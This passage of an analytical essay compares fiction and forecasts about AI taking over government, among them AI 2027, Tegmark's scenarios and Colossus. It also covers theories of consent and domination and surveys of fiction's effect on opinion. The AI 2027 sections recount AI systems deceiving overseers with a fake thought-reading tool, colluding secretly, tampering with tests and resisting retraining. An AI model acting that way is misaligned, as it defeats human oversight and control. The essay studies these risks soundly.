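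Later in the book Tegmark sets out twelve possible outcomes, which *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises for the institute. In the *benevolent dictator* outcome, everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing. In Tegmark's account the AI gets rid of poverty and disease and divides the world into sectors for different ways of life, rather like the Thunderhead's Charter Regions. People can move between sectors, but they lose any say in where humanity is going. Some also find their lives pointless, because the AI could deal at once with any challenge left to them.

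A *protector god* makes people happier by intervening so discreetly that they still feel in charge of their own destiny, and many doubt that it exists. The downside, Tegmark points out, is that it has to let some preventable suffering happen to avoid being noticed.

The protector god protects only people's feeling of control, though it may at first seem to respect them more than the dictator does. Under the dictator, a citizen at least knows what she has lost and can complain about it. In "The Evitable Conflict", Calvin defends the Machines' secrecy on similar grounds, but the worst they did was put a few people out of work. A protector god might let a child die of a disease it could cure so that other people can go on believing they run the world. It is hard to imagine the parents agreeing to that, and nobody can ask them without revealing the secret.

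Two more of the twelve outcomes are the *gatekeeper* and the *enslaved god*. A gatekeeper is an AI whose only job is to prevent another superintelligence, so it resembles a Nanny with far fewer duties. Its drawback is that technology stops advancing at some point. An enslaved god is a superintelligence that people confine and use, for good or ill depending on who they are, which is roughly what the Omegas have done with Prometheus.

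Tegmark thinks people should ask which future they want, not just what will happen. In *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017), he asked them to pick a favourite from the twelve scenarios and say who should be in control if superintelligence arrives. The published tally covers the first 14,866 respondents. They all chose to take a survey that accompanied his book, so even a large majority among them would be poor evidence of what the public wants.

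### A forecast in the form of a story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) goes further than Tegmark by presenting a story as the team's best guess about the next few years. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the team's material to make it readable. The team wrote the first few months, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than a hundred people.

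AI 2027 has two endings. The first follows the team's guesses about what would happen. They wrote the second afterwards, from the same starting point, to depict a more hopeful outcome, so the two shouldn't be treated as equally likely.

Both versions of *AI 2027* begin with an American company, OpenBrain, which uses its AIs to speed up its own research and stays slightly ahead of a Chinese rival, DeepCent. By the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers suspect that their newest model, Agent-4, is *misaligned*, meaning that its goals are not the ones they tried to give it. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. The government then sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company executives, which has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind.

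### The race ending

If the committee carries on, Agent-4 designs its own successor, Agent-5. Agent-4 is supposed to make Agent-5 follow OpenBrain's rules, but secretly builds it to serve Agent-4 instead. Agent-5 wins over the committee with carefully prepared evidence, such as a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts. The tool works in every test but wrongly reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless.

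Nobody votes to let Agent-5 govern. Officials consult it for hours every day, and come to feel that losing it would be like losing their laptop and their best friend together. Humans could probably still "pull the plug", as Ascher's local newspaper promised in 1961, so Agent-5 takes care not to give them a reason. By mid-2028 it still needs permission for important decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. The officials become this dependent within a few months, whereas people in "The Machine Stops" took generations. They still know how to govern, but they get better results by deferring to Agent-5.

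Agent-5 then persuades American commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, tells Beijing the same about the United States. The two AIs have already agreed to help each other against the humans. Each country hands more of its military to its AI and deploys drones and missiles across its territory. In 2029, after much AI-assisted debate, the governments agree to end the build-up and use AI peacefully for everyone's benefit.

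To guarantee the deal, the AIs propose that both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, whose goal would be for both to flourish. Under international monitoring, the Americans ceremonially replace every chip that runs Agent-5, and the Chinese replace those that run their own AI. But the AIs have actually negotiated a compromise between their own goals, which Consensus-1 will carry out instead. Both governments pay for this merger and send inspectors to make sure it happens, whereas Colossus and Guardian joined forces over a cable that their governments tried to cut.

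The slogan of the treaty is "trust, but verify". Inspectors can confirm that the old chips are gone and that the new ones run Consensus-1, but they can't confirm its goals, because two superintelligences designed it and people have only those systems' account of its purpose. Each successful inspection therefore helps to complete the handover. Afterwards Consensus-1 controls the weapons and the economy, and no rival is left for anyone to turn to. Rodriguez and Cox, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, give the scenario's two outcomes as human extinction, which is how the race ends, and an irreversible concentration of power.

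### The slowdown ending

In the second ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers lock the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 have been using to communicate, question isolated copies about their work, and catch them telling contradictory lies. They shut Agent-4 down and build replacements, starting with models that reason in plain English so that people can see what they are doing. By April 2028 this work has led to Safer-4, a superintelligence that apparently has the goals its makers intended, though they can't be certain because AIs wrote most of the tests and most of the argument that it is safe.

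Meanwhile, the American government has merged the other leading American AI companies into OpenBrain to keep the country's lead over China. OpenBrain now has half the world's computing power for AI. The Oversight Committee, now ten to twenty executives and officials, must approve any change to the AI's instructions. This reduces the danger from the AI itself, but the committee could do much more harm if it acted badly.

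The arms race happens anyway. At a summit in June 2028, some American delegates wear earpieces so that Safer-4 can advise them, the Chinese have laptops connected to DeepCent-2, and the AIs largely direct the talks. The Americans warn that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer a set of tests. China runs them on its own computers, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans then ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security on those computers, since it could have tampered with the tests, and the discussion stalls.

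In July DeepCent-2 secretly admits to Safer-4 that it cares nothing for China and wants to gather resources and do research forever. The two agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space, because its side is stronger, and DeepCent-2 will get the rest. DeepCent-2 will also let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few percent more. They draw up a decoy treaty for the public that gives both countries almost everything they asked for. DeepCent-2 tells its government only about the decoy, while Safer-4 tells the White House the truth.

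Consensus-1 also appears here. Its top priority is to enforce the secret bargain, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it. Factories switch to making chips that can run only Consensus-1. Once it runs on most of the chips in both countries, neither government could break the treaty without first winning a civil war against its own machines.

The arrangement was deliberately made hard to undo because the two countries don't trust each other, and a treaty that either could quietly cancel would not have stopped the arms race. The President in *Colossus* wanted a threat that nobody could withdraw for much the same reason. But this means neither government can back out, and China doesn't know what has been promised.

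An ordinary American would find it very difficult to tell which ending she was living in. In both, she would see a frightening build-up, then a popular treaty, new chips and a booming economy in which people are happy to let AI take their jobs. The endings differ in that in the second, the White House knows what the AIs agreed and the American AI means well, but she has no way to check either.

Around 2030, pro-democracy protests in China grow into a bloodless coup that the AIs have been planning for years. Free elections follow, and countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control. This would be a great improvement for many people in China, but by the time they voted, two AIs and a handful of foreigners would already have made the most important decisions about their country.

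The American Oversight Committee controls the AIs. When voters ask the Vice President during the 2028 campaign who is in charge of the AIs, he mentions a group of national security experts and technocrats. His opponent says Congress should be in charge, and he answers that Congress would be too slow. *AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee gives up its power or uses it to end democracy for good. Members who believe in democracy might tip off Congress or the press. Others might want to keep power because they fear that a superintelligent detective working for somebody else would uncover their old crimes. The scenario suggests that the members would probably settle the matter among themselves in 2028, long before the public noticed the issue.

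Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they don't recommend this ending either, and that it makes optimistic assumptions about how easily researchers could fix a misaligned AI. But it is the only one of the two endings that leaves any humans in power.

### Judging a forecast that is also a story

Each event added to a scenario makes the whole sequence less likely to come true, but a story with a leaked memo, a 6–4 vote and delegates in earpieces is much more convincing than a bare statement that AIs might collude. Arguing from fiction is therefore risky, even when the writer has done a lot of research.

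The team concedes part of this, calling its task impossible and comparing it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. But armed forces still rehearse wars over Taiwan, because working through the details exposes questions nobody had thought to ask. If the team had written only that a superintelligence would find some way to win, critics would have had nothing to dispute. A critic of the secret bargain, for example, can ask why Safer-4 would trust DeepCent-2 at all. *AI 2027* answers that it doesn't, so the two design an enforcer.

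The team also argues that concrete predictions let people see later who was right. Kokotajlo wrote a similar scenario in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It got many things wrong, but it foresaw American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing 100 million dollars. That record is impressive on technology and trade policy, but it offers much less support for the later chapters of *AI 2027*, where the team guesses how machines cleverer than any human would bargain with each other. The team compares this to predicting the moves of a far better chess player.

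The team has since qualified or changed parts of the scenario. In November 2025 it added a note explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year for AI to match people at most intellectual work, and that its median estimates had been somewhat later. Many readers had presumably taken the title as a deadline. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a new scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, drops the premise that one American company is far ahead, because several real companies were close together at the start of 2026. In it, OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind. This affects the handover as well as the timetable, since a single committee can hardly control the decisive AI if three companies each have one.

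In 2026 the team also published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario describing the future it would prefer. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China make a verified deal in this scenario to ban runaway growth in AI's abilities. Superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a decade spent making it safe, spreading its power widely and keeping everything reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, who also worked on *AI 2027*, as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

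This treaty restrains the AIs, whereas the two treaties in *AI 2027* put an AI in charge. But the plan needs a kind of cooperation that governments refuse in both of the same forecasters' earlier endings. In one, China offers huge concessions in exchange for a pause, and the American President declines because he is winning. In the other, diplomats spend December 2027 discussing a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate, then do nothing because neither side wants to appear to give in.

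## What the stories share, where they differ, and whether their arguments hold

A president, a senator or a few scattered householders decide many of the handovers in these stories, and hardly anyone gets to vote on one.

| Story | Handed over | Who decides | Mandate | Revocable? | People behind the machine? | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Machine Stops" (1909) | Daily life | Nobody; people drift into it | Provide for every need | No; nobody understands it | No | It breaks down and its users die |
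| "With Folded Hands" (1947) | Property, work and every risk | Householders and firms, one by one | Serve, obey and guard men from harm | No, by design | No | The humanoids stay |
| "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | Economic planning | People who find the economy too hard to run | Keep people, or humanity, from harm | Only in appearance | No | The Machines carry on, perhaps ruling in secret |
| *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960) | World policy | Governments, after a war | Keep order and prevent war | Only by revolt | Partly; Dill filters its information | Rebels destroy it |
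| *Colossus* (1966) | The nuclear arsenal | The American President | Defend the country and the free world | No, by design | No | It rules the world |
| *This Perfect Day* (1970) | Jobs, marriages, births and deaths | Founders of a world union | Whatever Wei programs | Only by sabotage | Yes, Wei | Chip blows it up |
| "The Life and Times of Multivac" (1975) | All government | Nobody, as far as Asimov tells | Human happiness | Only by sabotage | No | Bakst disconnects it |
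| The Culture novels (1987–2012) | Most administration, to many Minds | Nobody at any one moment | None laid down | Partly, by voting or leaving | No | The Culture carries on |
| *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) | Surveillance feeds | A senator and the officials he wins over | Eliminate threats to national security | Only during the one-day trial | Greer, who means to serve it | A virus destroys Samaritan |
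| The *Scythe* trilogy (2016–2019) | Government, except killing | People in general, with no recorded vote | Look after everyone | No procedure shown | No, though scythes stay outside its control | Its rule continues |
| *Life 3.0* (2017) | Media, markets, then government | A secret company team | The team's plans | No | Yes, the Omega Team | A world government |
| *AI 2027*, race ending (2025) | Weapons and the economy | Two governments, on AI advice | Make both countries flourish | No | No | Human extinction |
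| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending (2025) | Enforcement of a treaty | Two governments, one of them deceived | Keep a secret bargain | Only by civil war | Yes, an American committee | A world government under American control |

No population in the table votes to accept or remove its machine. Rebels or saboteurs destroy Vulcan 3, Uni, Multivac and Samaritan. *AI 2027* comes closest to a lawful reversal, where a committee votes to slow down and researchers shut down Agent-4, but Agent-4 isn't governing anybody yet.

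This agreement between the stories is weak evidence about real handovers. A novel about a machine that parliament could easily switch off would be dull, so writers have a reason to leave out the off switch whether or not engineers would.

The stories disagree more about what goes wrong. The humanoids do what their inventor asked, but he asked for the wrong thing. Samaritan and Consensus-1 have aims of their own, so better wording wouldn't have helped. In *Life 3.0* the machine obeys, and the public ought to worry about the people it obeys. A government could therefore spend years perfecting the AI's mandate and still fail because the AI ignored it or its owner rewrote it.

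### Whether people can bind themselves and their grandchildren

Fear of war or terrorism drives about half of these handovers. The classic argument for giving up freedom in return for safety is in *Leviathan* (1651), which the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes published after a civil war. He argues that people with no common ruler live in fear of one another, and can escape by agreeing with one another to accept one. Each says, in effect, "I authorize and give up my right of governing myself", on condition that the others do the same. Hobbes has a man or an assembly in mind as the ruler, but a machine might do, since he calls the state an "artificial man".

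Hobbes also helps explain why the machine so often ends up ruling the whole world. He says a group is large enough to be safe when its enemy's advantage in numbers is too small to decide a war. Once a few missiles can destroy a country, no group is large enough, and the same reasoning leads to a single ruler for everybody.

In Hobbes's account, the ruler makes no promise to the subjects, so it can't break one, and they may not replace it. He also holds that an agreement made under threat is valid. People who submit to a conqueror to save their lives have consented, just as people who choose a king out of fear of their neighbours have. Colossus's "Obey me and live" would therefore be a valid offer.

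Yet even Hobbes gives subjects more rights than most of these machines do. He says subjects must obey only as long as the ruler can protect them, and a man may resist anyone who comes to kill him, even after a lawful sentence. Under these rules, a member of Levin's Family could refuse the fatal injection at sixty-two, and the survivors of Los Angeles would have good grounds to stop obeying Colossus.

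The agreement has to include everyone, which rules out most of the stories in the table. Even if a whole generation agreed, its grandchildren would be born under a ruler they had never chosen. Hobbes argues that children owe obedience to whoever keeps them alive and could have let them die, and he treats this as a kind of consent. By that standard, Vashti in "The Machine Stops" consented to the Machine by living on the air it supplied. A century after Hobbes, David Hume mocked the similar idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea.

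A defender of Hobbes can reply that every government rules people who never agreed to it. Nobody asked today's Americans to approve the constitution of 1787, but they can amend it, elect new people to run it, or emigrate. These options are poor substitutes for consent, but Colossus offers none of them, and an inherited ruler is tolerable only if people can remove it.

But an arrangement that people can cancel may not keep them safe. Forbin's team sealed the mountain so that no spy could reach a switch. They could have taken a middle course, which Philip Pettit, a philosopher of freedom, illustrates with an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* repeats it: Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return them without twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. This protects her from a weak moment but still lets her change her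 mind.

A switch that worked only after six months of public notice would have been very useful to Congress without being any use to a spy. An enemy could still have waited for the six months to end, and once Colossus began firing missiles, the switch would have helped only if the machine couldn't stop the countdown. But it shows that people can make a firm commitment without making it permanent. Andrea's daughter would be in a much worse position if Bob kept the keys after Andrea died and said he took instructions only from Andrea.

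### Whether better results give a better right to rule

Asimov's Calvin doesn't care who agreed to the Machines, because she thinks they govern better than people do. Philosophers have a similar argument for *epistocracy*, rule by the knowledgeable. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) sets out its steps, following the philosopher David Estlund. Some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them. Some people know more about which outcomes those are. If those people have most or all of the authority, the procedure is more likely to produce good outcomes and therefore to be legitimate. So authority should go to them.

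Estlund sets out this argument to reject it, and he can do so without denying that experts know more. He says a government that forces people to obey must be able to justify itself with reasons they can understand and could accept. A surgeon may know far better than her patient what he needs, but she still has to explain the operation before he consents to it.

Danaher applies this objection to what he calls *algocracy*, government in which computer programs organise the information and so limit what people can do or understand. He means systems that officials already use, for instance to choose whose taxes to audit, not computers that seize power. He argues that for decisions to be legitimate, people must be able to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on such systems leaves less room for both and so threatens legitimacy.

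Danaher's example of how this happens is an Amazon warehouse. A program puts each item wherever there is a free shelf, so very different products sit side by side, and workers can find anything only by following the program's directions. Everyone understands that this saves space and time, but nobody could run the warehouse without the program. Danaher thinks understanding a system's purpose isn't enough when a government uses it. People facing a tax audit need to know roughly what the system looks for, not just that it is good at finding tax cheats, so that they can object.

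By this standard, the Machines of "The Evitable Conflict" fail even if Calvin is right about them, because the public knows what they are for but nobody can follow their reasoning.

But defenders of the argument from results have a good reply, and Danaher supplies much of it. People already obey decisions they couldn't explain, such as rules on which drugs are safe. Human judgement can also be opaque and unfair. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky suggests that automated decisions could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and that some of the unease about automation comes from a majority used to having that bias in its favour. Danaher doesn't endorse this, because programmers can build their own biases into a system, but it is still a useful challenge to anyone who assumes that human decisions are fairer. Bakst thinks much the same about Multivac's court.

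Danaher thinks both procedure and outcome matter. A court shouldn't torture witnesses even when this would make its verdicts more accurate, and a respectful process isn't good enough if it leads to disaster. This seems right, and it means good results can excuse some loss of understanding. A town might reasonably accept a traffic system that no councillor understands, because everyone can see whether the jams have gone and the council can switch it off. A system that decides how many children people may have would be harder to accept, because residents could disagree for ever about whether it was working.

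He also doubts that human review would solve the problem. A reviewer can't follow a system that is too complex, and if only specialists can follow it, everyone else has to trust them, which brings back rule by the knowledgeable. Giving citizens their own AI advisers may not help either, since people may add little to what the AI advises. In the human-computer chess teams of the time, top players could be a handicap because they kept second-guessing the computer. The American delegates in *AI 2027* also add little, as they negotiate chiefly by repeating what an AI tells them through their earpieces.

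### Whether a kind master is still a master

Danaher's objection would lose much of its force if a machine explained everything patiently and well, but Pettit's would still hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces it with the example of slaves whose master means well and mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is only the absence of interference, these slaves are largely free, and one who learns to avoid trouble by reading his master's moods becomes freer. Many people find this absurd, because the master could start whipping them at any time.

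Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, holds that people are free when they are not subject to anyone else's will, "even a benevolent other". He imagines a person facing several open doors and a doorkeeper who can shut any of them. The person can walk through whichever he likes, but only because the doorkeeper allows it. Bakst, who wins Multivac's trust, is much like the slave who studies his master, since Multivac could still refuse him.

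Pettit's account also gives Byerley an answer to Calvin's claim that mankind never had a say in its future. For Pettit, a choice is unfree in the relevant sense only when another agent controls it. A drought may leave a farmer with fewer options, but it has no will for him to obey. If the Machines are agents, people have exchanged hazards for a master. If they are only calculators, they can't dominate anybody, and the objection applies to whoever gives them their orders. Wei certainly counts as a master, whether or not Uni is an agent.

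Pettit also explains what is wrong with making people content. On Hobbes's account of freedom, a person is unfree only when something blocks what he wants to do. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin objected that this kind of account would let a prisoner free himself by learning to like prison. Williamson's humanoids use brain surgery to make people like their confinement, and Levin's doctors use monthly injections.

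The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several critics object to the whole approach, saying that freedom from domination is really just security against interference. If they are right, a master who will certainly never interfere takes away no freedom. No human master could guarantee that, but Shusterman's infallible Thunderhead comes close. Republicans reply that it is better to reduce the master's power than to look for a better master. That is sound advice for real people, who could never check the guarantee, but it has less force inside the trilogy, where Shusterman supplies the guarantee himself. A reader who would rather be safe than independent isn't making a logical mistake.

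A more promising reply is that republicans object only to arbitrary power, meaning power that nothing controls. Some of them think reliable rules that everybody knows are enough to control it. A machine might pass this test better than any king, because it doesn't take bribes or lose its temper, and the humanoids even wear their motto on their name plates. But the encyclopedia describes a community where known rules govern life down to the tiniest detail. Its members are free from arbitrary power but, like Underhill under the humanoids, have almost nothing left to choose.

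Other republicans, including Pettit, say that the people affected must control the power themselves, as Andrea controls Bob. The Culture partly meets this condition, while the other machines in the table make little attempt to. A machine that fully met it would dominate nobody, but it would be more like a civil servant than a ruler.

### What the plots leave out

Real governments have long experience of delegating power within limits. The US Congress, for example, sets the goals of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, and limits its methods, but otherwise lets it use its own judgement. Almost none of the stories includes a similar arrangement. The closest examples are Finch's limits on the Machine and the one-day trial of Samaritan, neither of which lasts.

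Danaher borrows a three-way distinction from the debate about military robots. A system can need a human command before it acts, act alone while a human watches and can overrule it, or act with no human involved. A tax office could use any of the three, and could go back to an earlier one if something went wrong. The President in *Colossus* uses the third for nuclear weapons from the first morning, without trying the other two.

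Courts are equally scarce. A judge with a humanoid assistant at his side declares Underhill bankrupt, Multivac tries the man who attacked it, and Vigilance holds a trial at gunpoint. No judge in the table's stories rules on whether the handover was lawful. In Europe, a 1995 directive already gave people a right not to be subject to certain important decisions made by computer alone. It had exceptions, and Danaher's doubts about human review apply to it, but people with a grievance had somewhere to take it.

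States rarely negotiate in these stories. Many writers begin with a world government already in place, so they don't have to explain why countries agreed to it. *AI 2027* is the exception, with its summits and decoy treaty, and perhaps for that reason it is one of the few stories where an outsider could identify the day the talks went wrong.

Slow drift is also rare after Forster, probably because a story with no attack and no particular enemy is hard to dramatise. Readers who know AI mainly from these plots may therefore watch for an attack and overlook slow drift.

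### Drift and coup: two analyses of 2025

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe such a drift in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because these systems need them. A government needs taxpayers, officials to apply its laws, and soldiers, who could refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI can do all this work more cheaply, that need disappears. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant.

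People can gradually lose control of government even if no AI wants power. Oil states are a partial precedent, because a government funded by oil depends less on its citizens and tends to listen to them less. Competition makes the loss of control hard to stop. A company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps them in charge may fall behind its neighbours. The obvious remedies can also backfire. If the state shares out the wealth that AI produces, it gains economic leverage over citizens who no longer have any over it.

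"The Machine Stops" comes closest to the gradual loss of human control that Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment*, since its committee still meets but controls very little. "With Folded Hands" is similar in that separate decisions ruin Underhill. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop investing in skills that machines will soon have, and Underhill's daughter Gay gives up the violin for much the same reason. But one brain on Wing IV directs all the humanoids, while nobody directs the process described in the paper.

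*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these gradual scenarios for assuming that technology will advance without interruption while people lose their influence. Forster didn't assume this, since in his story the drift destroys the machine as well as its users.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns about people who deliberately use AI to seize power. Every past coup has needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and AI could let a small group do without them. The dangers it describes are AI systems that serve one leader rather than the law, systems with secret loyalties that inspectors fail to find, and a few people keeping the most capable systems to themselves. Tegmark's Omega Team fits the third almost exactly. Wei's control of Uni fits the second, since the whole world thinks Uni serves the Family. The committee in the slowdown ending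 of *AI 2027* could carry out a coup whenever it liked.

Greer is harder to classify because he plots as if planning a coup, then asks Samaritan for its orders. One reader discussing *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that the two dangers go together, because people who seize power through AI have to trust the AI and can't easily use other people to keep it in check. Greer was happy to serve, but a more selfish plotter might also have ended up taking orders from the AI.

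*Colossus* fits neither analysis well, since its handover takes one morning and nobody plots to rule. But it tests an idea that both share, that rulers who need people's help have to take some notice of them. This is true only if people can safely refuse to help, and in *Colossus* they dare not refuse, even though the machine never stops needing them.

Precautions against one danger may make the other worse. Sharing the most capable AI among several companies would make a coup harder, but it would also increase the competition that pushes them to put machines in charge. Putting one body in control would ease that competition. In the slowdown ending, the government does this by merging the leading American companies, but it also creates the committee that nobody can remove.

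## What experiments and surveys show about fiction's effect on opinion

To find out whether novels make people overlook a slow handover, researchers have to study the audience rather than the books. Those who have done so have mostly found modest effects, some of them the opposite of what critics of *The Terminator* worry about.

### How a story might change a mind

*Cultivation* is the theory that long exposure to a kind of media shifts what viewers believe about the world. George Gerbner and his colleagues developed it in the 1970s to explain the influence of television as a whole, and later researchers applied it to particular genres. Someone who has watched machines seize power in thirty films may come to think that clever machines tend to do this, even if she has forgotten the plots. In this theory no single film matters much, so a half-hour experiment with one clip can't really test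 it.

*Narrative transportation* means absorption in a story, which can happen in one sitting. Psychologists who study it think absorbed readers are less likely to question what a story implies, and so more likely to believe it. For example, a reader absorbed in "With Folded Hands" worries about how Underhill will get out of a house with no doorknobs instead of asking whether a whole town would really sign its property away.

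The political scientists Daniel and Musgrave (2017) proposed that fiction gives people "synthetic experiences". Young and Carpenter explain on the website Good Authority that these experiences train people to think in slightly different ways. Someone who has seen *WarGames* has in a sense already watched a computer take charge of missile launches. The idea could matter a good deal for rule by AI, because nobody has lived under a ruling machine and so people have no real memories to compare with the fictional ones.

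### Dystopian fiction and rebellion

The best evidence that a story can change political opinion comes from three experiments in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018). Jones and Paris gave Americans passages and film clips from *The Hunger Games*, in which a cruel government makes children fight to the death on television. In one experiment, another group got *Divergent*, about a society that sorts its young people into factions. A control group answered the questions before seeing any fiction. Participants in the first experiment were typically in their early thirties, and those in the other two were students aged about twenty.

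Jones and Paris asked how far various actions are justified if people perceive a government as unjust. Participants answered with a slider that ran from never to always justifiable. These are the average scores out of 100 for the 550 people in the main comparison, across all three studies:

| Action | No story | *The Hunger Games* |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 |
| Damaging property | 28 | 34 |
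| Cyber-attacks | 30 | 34 |
| Violent protest | 21 | 27 |
| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 |

Opinion of civil disobedience did not change, perhaps because most people already approved of it. Approval of the more drastic actions rose by roughly five to seven points. In the first study, *Divergent* raised approval of armed rebellion by ten points, but the resulting average of 27 was still much nearer to "never" than to "always".

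Jones and Paris also tested whether any account of a rebellion would have had the same effect. In the third study, some students read about real protests in Thailand and watched footage of them. These students scored violent protest at 23, while those given *The Hunger Games* scored it at 30, so the fictional rebellion seems to have been more persuasive than the real one. But this comparison included only 157 students, and the two groups differed in their party loyalties.

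There are other reasons for caution. Participants answered in the same session, and the effect may have faded within days. They answered by moving a slider, which committed them to nothing. The researchers also used one-tailed tests on these questions, which can detect a change only in the predicted direction and make it easier for a small difference to count as significant.

Trust in politicians was almost the same with and without the story, and support for open political debate rose slightly. *The Hunger Games* apparently changed people's views of what citizens may rightly do to a bad government without persuading them that their own politicians were worse. If stories about ruling machines work in the same way, *This Perfect Day* might make readers more willing to excuse Chip for blowing up Uni, but no more worried that somebody will build such a machine.

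People who knew *The Hunger Games* before the experiment also scored the drastic actions higher, by seven or eight points. This difference shouldn't be counted as part of the story's effect, because nobody had assigned them to read it, and people who enjoy tales of rebellion may have been more rebellious to begin with.

### Killer robots and science fiction fans

Young and Carpenter's own experiment, published in 2018, was about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots". Supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using films to scare the public, and both sides assume that the films have this effect.

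Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to test whether science fiction affects opinion on autonomous weapons. They varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots". They also asked everyone which science fiction films and series they had seen, half of them before the weapons questions and half after. According to Good Authority, neither the name nor the early reminder of the films made a significant difference to opinion among the public as a whole.

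An effect did appear among people who had seen a lot of science fiction. They were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and they opposed them even more strongly if they had answered the film questions first. The fans had picked their own films, so their greater opposition may have come from something else about them. The effect of question order is better evidence that thinking about films can change an answer, because the researchers chose the order. But that result comes from a small part of the sample, where chance differences are common.

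*A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on science fiction, AI and robots, reports that people who watched frightening series such as *The Terminator* were more likely to oppose the weapons than people who watched hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*. Science fiction may therefore be too broad a category to have one effect, since its fans include both people brought up on *Colossus* and people brought up on the Culture novels.

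Young and Carpenter think most opposition comes from legitimate worries about the weapons themselves. When they let people explain their views, few mentioned science fiction, and many gave moral or tactical reasons. Their conclusion is reasonable, although people don't always know where their worries came from. The answers also date from 2013, when hardly anyone had used an AI that could hold a conversation.

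### What people who watch science fiction think of AI

Most surveys in this field compare people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who don't. In one that Pintér describes, Liang and Lee surveyed 1,541 American adults in 2015. About 26 percent reported moderate or high fear of autonomous robots and AI. People who watched more science fiction were more afraid, even after the researchers controlled for demographic differences.

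For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues used focus groups and an online survey and found that Americans' knowledge of AI was patchy. When asked for one word to describe AI, 11 percent of participants named a fictional machine such as R2-D2 or HAL 9000, according to Pintér. Participants thought *Black Mirror*, a mostly grim series about technology, was the most realistic portrayal of AI. In the survey, the researchers also found a link between people's beliefs about AI in entertainment and about real AI. This link doesn't show that entertainment shaped their views, because a person who already thinks AI is dangerous will naturally find *Black Mirror* realistic.

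A survey that links watching films about AI with fear of AI can't show by itself that the films caused the fear. Films may make people afraid of AI, or people who are already afraid of it may enjoy films that match their views. A third factor, such as a childhood interest in machines, could also produce both the opinions and the viewing. Researchers can adjust for differences such as age, income or politics, but only for those the survey measured.

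In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues surveyed 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn, to test whether people's viewing in the spring predicted how their opinion of AI changed afterwards. Overall, it didn't. Science fiction viewers were neither more nor less supportive of AI in the spring, and their opinions didn't shift in either direction by the autumn.

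But viewers differed according to what else they did. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the regular viewers ended up more supportive of AI than people who never watched science fiction, by 2.89 to 2.30 on a scale from 0 to 4. Among regular viewers, those who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues ended up at 1.77, while those who never did so ended up at 2.65. (These are estimates from a statistical model, which holds other differences constant.)

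Brewer and colleagues suggest that news about AI was mostly favourable, so it encouraged viewers to take the friendly machines seriously and discount the menacing ones. Conversation may do the reverse, because people would rather talk about a murderous computer than a helpful one. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't ask which films people had seen or what they said about them. These patterns and the effect of combining news and conversation together explained less than an additional 1% of the variation in opinion.

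The researchers also asked people what the words "artificial intelligence" first brought to mind. About 11 percent mentioned science fiction, and 56 of the 1,936 people, or about 3 percent, said that AI would take over or end the world. Others may have thought of this without writing it down, since most answered in a word or two, but it was hardly the public's usual reaction in 2020.

People can support a technology even when fiction portrays it as frightening. In February 2024, researchers surveyed 1,015 American adults through Qualtrics about two technologies that don't exist yet, mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) and terraforming (making other planets habitable). People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of both, although *Black Mirror* has shown copied minds working as prisoners and suffering endless electrocution. How immersed viewers said they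 became partly explained the link for terraforming, but not for mind uploading.

This survey ran only once, so it can't show whether the stories created the enthusiasm. It does make it harder to assume that a warning will put people off. A reader of "With Folded Hands", for example, could come away very afraid of the humanoids and still want one to do housework.

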